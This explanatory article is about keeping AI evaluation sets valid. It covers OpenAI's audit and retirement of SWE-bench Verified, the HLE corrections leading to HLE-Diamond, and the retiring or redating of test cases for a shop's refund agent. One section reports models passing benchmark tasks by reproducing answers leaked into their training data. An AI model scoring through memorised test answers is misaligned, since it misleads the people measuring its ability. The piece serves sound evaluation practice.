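OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that its o3 model often failed. Selecting problems this way is sensible for finding tests that reject correct fixes, but it can easily miss tests that accept incorrect ones.

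Corrections can also change scores a great deal. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physics researchers reviewed six benchmarks and found that faults in the benchmarks explained most of the audited answers that graders had marked wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on one set of physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The reviewers repaired some questions and dropped others, so the two averages don't cover the same questions.

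That 78.7% isn't comparable with another model's score on the uncorrected questions. The shop likewise has to compare its agents on the same version of the set. If only a grader has changed, the shop can regrade the saved traces. If the messages, policy or database have changed, it has to run new trials for both agents.

### How good cases go out of date

A case can go out of date even if nobody made a mistake. A policy change may reverse the right answer. Customers may stop sending a certain kind of message, for instance because a new returns page fills in the order number for them. Or agents may improve until every version passes the case.

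hamel.dev recommends regular error analysis to catch such changes. The teams its authors have seen typically do a full review every two to four weeks, for which it suggests at least 100 fresh traces, with another 10 to 20 each week in between. If the shop finds that nobody has sent a certain kind of request for six months, it can usually drop the matching cases. Requests for a stranger's order details are an exception, since one mistake would be serious however rarely anyone asks.

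Frequent new versions make it harder to track scores over time. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, delayed updates to its benchmark index to keep it stable through several major model launches. In September 2026 it removed GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart. The shop has less reason to wait because it has only two agents to rerun.

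### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

It found the faulty tests described earlier, and it also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. The tasks come from public code repositories, which many companies use as training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework involved, added the parameter in about version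 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some of the tasks. In one case Gemini did this when given only the task's ID.

Leaked answers make faulty tests more misleading. If a test requires the name used in the original fix, a correct solution with a different name fails, but a model trained on that fix can pass by reproducing it. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting scores. Repairing the tests wouldn't have removed the answers from the training data. If the shop's cases leaked into a model's training data, the shop would have to replace them, however good their pass rules were.

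### How Humanity's Last Exam became HLE-Diamond

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult academic questions, has gone through several rounds of correction. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI invited experts to submit questions, and sent a question to human reviewers only if several frontier models couldn't answer it. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 met that condition. Any selection based on models' failures also lets through questions whose official answer is wrong.

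In early 2025 the organisers removed errors that the public had reported through a bug bounty. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, checked them by hand, and removed those that were easy to look up. They froze the final set at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

HLE still contained errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a separate project that checked its questions, answers and explanations, and repaired faulty ones. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

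The Center for AI Safety also maintains HLE-Rolling, a copy of HLE that it updates with community feedback. Scale Labs presents it as a successor for when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point where the remaining failures mostly reflect faults in the questions. HLE-Rolling also replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Corrections tend to raise scores and harder questions lower them, so a model could get the same score on two quite different versions. Score changes would be clearer if the corrections came in one version and the harder questions in the next.

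In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and a language model checks the answers. The company still lists the original HLE separately as a legacy test. The different name makes people less likely to compare new scores with those from the old questions.

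### What to do with cases that always pass

hamel.dev advises running such cases less often or retiring them, starting with those that need an expensive judge. Trivedy also recommends a "spring cleaning" of evals that no longer tell developers anything. LangChain's *How we build evals for Deep Agents* adds that every eval a team keeps influences the agent, because developers adjust prompts and tools until it passes. That seems a stronger argument against outdated cases that fail than against ones that always pass.

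Anthropic, by contrast, keeps such cases in its regression suites. Trivedy partly agrees, since LangChain keeps some evals that should always pass and distrusts a run when they suddenly fail.

The six parcel-locker cases are a good reason to keep cases that an agent always passes. The old agent had passed all six in every trial. If the shop had retired them for that reason, it would have released a new agent that refused valid refunds to customers who use lockers.

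But the easy tier also takes up half of the 4,000 conversations in a full release test. For cases that have passed every trial in several releases, the shop could start with three trials instead of ten and run the other seven only if one of them fails. If an update breaks such a case completely, all three trials will fail. If it makes the agent fail half the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one will fail (1 − 0.5³).

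When the shop retires a case, it should record the reason and keep the file, because a new model may bring back an old mistake.

Ryhl (2026) argues in *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets* that current evaluation methods are inadequate for agents that spend hours on complex tasks. This is plausible, because what such an agent faces later depends on what it did earlier, and repeated trials are expensive. Still, people do build fixed tests of long work, including one in Artificial Analysis's index with 91 tasks drawn from projects that represent weeks of office work. The shop agent's conversations last minutes, so a fixed set suits it well.

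### An experiment with growing test sets

Another possibility is to let the test set grow while developers edit the prompt. Lee and Kahng tried this with 16 people who knew some machine learning. Each participant wrote two prompts telling a model which user comments to block, one for a campus forum and one for a restaurant review site. For one prompt they used a plain editor and added test comments by hand. For the other they used the researchers' tool, which works as follows:

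1. A language model writes comments that the current prompt may handle badly.
2. The participant marks a wrong verdict and explains what is wrong with it.
3. The tool writes three similar comments, and the participant labels them to see whether the explanation holds more generally.
4. The tool suggests a change to the prompt.
5. All these comments join the test set, and the tool runs the old and new prompts on the whole set.

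Participants had up to ten minutes per prompt. Afterwards they labelled 20 real comments that were in neither test set, and the researchers checked how well each prompt reproduced those labels. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly blocked comments, was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 with the plain editor (p = 0.02). Participants also built larger test sets with the tool, averaging 14.2 comments compared with 7.9, but saved about as many prompt versions either way.

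The plain editor had no AI-written comments or suggested prompt changes, so the growing test set may explain only part of the improvement. In a simulation with fixed rules about what to block, accuracy on separate comments rose from 41% to 52% after one round, peaked at 59% after seven, and then levelled off.

Even with a growing set, Lee and Kahng measured the result on comments outside it. The shop can similarly let developers use a new failure as soon as the experts agree on its verdict, but count the case towards reported scores only from the next frozen version.

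### Extending the refund window to 45 days

If the shop extends its return window from 30 to 45 days after delivery, every case whose answer depends on dates needs rechecking, including some where the right answer stays the same.

| Kind of case | Effect of the new window | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Request on day 31 to 45, refused only for lateness | The right answer becomes a refund | Moves the delivery back so that the request comes after day 45 |
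| Valid request that looks late if the agent counts from the order date | The mistake may no longer lead to a refusal | Changes the dates so that it does |
| Customer on day 40 falsely claims that a manager approved a late refund | She no longer needs the lie | Moves the delivery back past day 45 |
| Kettle from January | Still too late | Keeps the dates |
| Request about someone else's account | Still forbidden | Keeps the dates |

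The lamp customer asked for her refund 27 days after delivery and 34 days after ordering. In the twin, she asked 33 days after delivery. Under the new policy she gets her money in both cases, so they no longer have opposite answers. The original also no longer tests the fault that put it in the set, because an agent that counts from the order date gets 34 days and still pays the refund.

The shop makes the order and delivery dates in both cases 15 days earlier. The original request now comes 42 days after delivery and 49 days after the order, and the twin's comes 48 days after delivery. An agent that counts from the order date will still wrongly refuse the original, and so will one that applies the old 30-day limit. Moving the dates also keeps the set at 100 should-do and 100 should-refuse cases, which reversing the answers would not have done.

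The new policy text goes into the test database for all 200 cases, so both agents need fresh trials on the whole set. The refund expert changes the held-out cases herself. Redated cases keep their tier labels until the new agent has a baseline, because the old agent will fail many of them for following the old policy. All this should be ready before the new window takes effect, because the prompt also tells the agent to count 30 days.

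Say that 24 cases need new dates, 12 on each side, and that the two agents get these invented scores.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | 176 cases with the same dates | 24 redated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 79% | 76% | 80% | 50% |
| New agent | Not run | 80% | 79% | 88% |

The old agent's 79% and the new agent's 80% aren't comparable because they come from different tests. On version 2, the new agent scores four points higher than the old one, entirely because of the redated cases. On the other 176 cases it scores one point lower, which could easily be noise. The shop can report that the new agent has mostly learned the 45-day window and shows no clear change elsewhere. The old agent's 50% on the redated cases is due to the policy change rather than a new fault. It refused all 24 requests, as the 30-day policy required, and 12 of those customers are now entitled to a refund.
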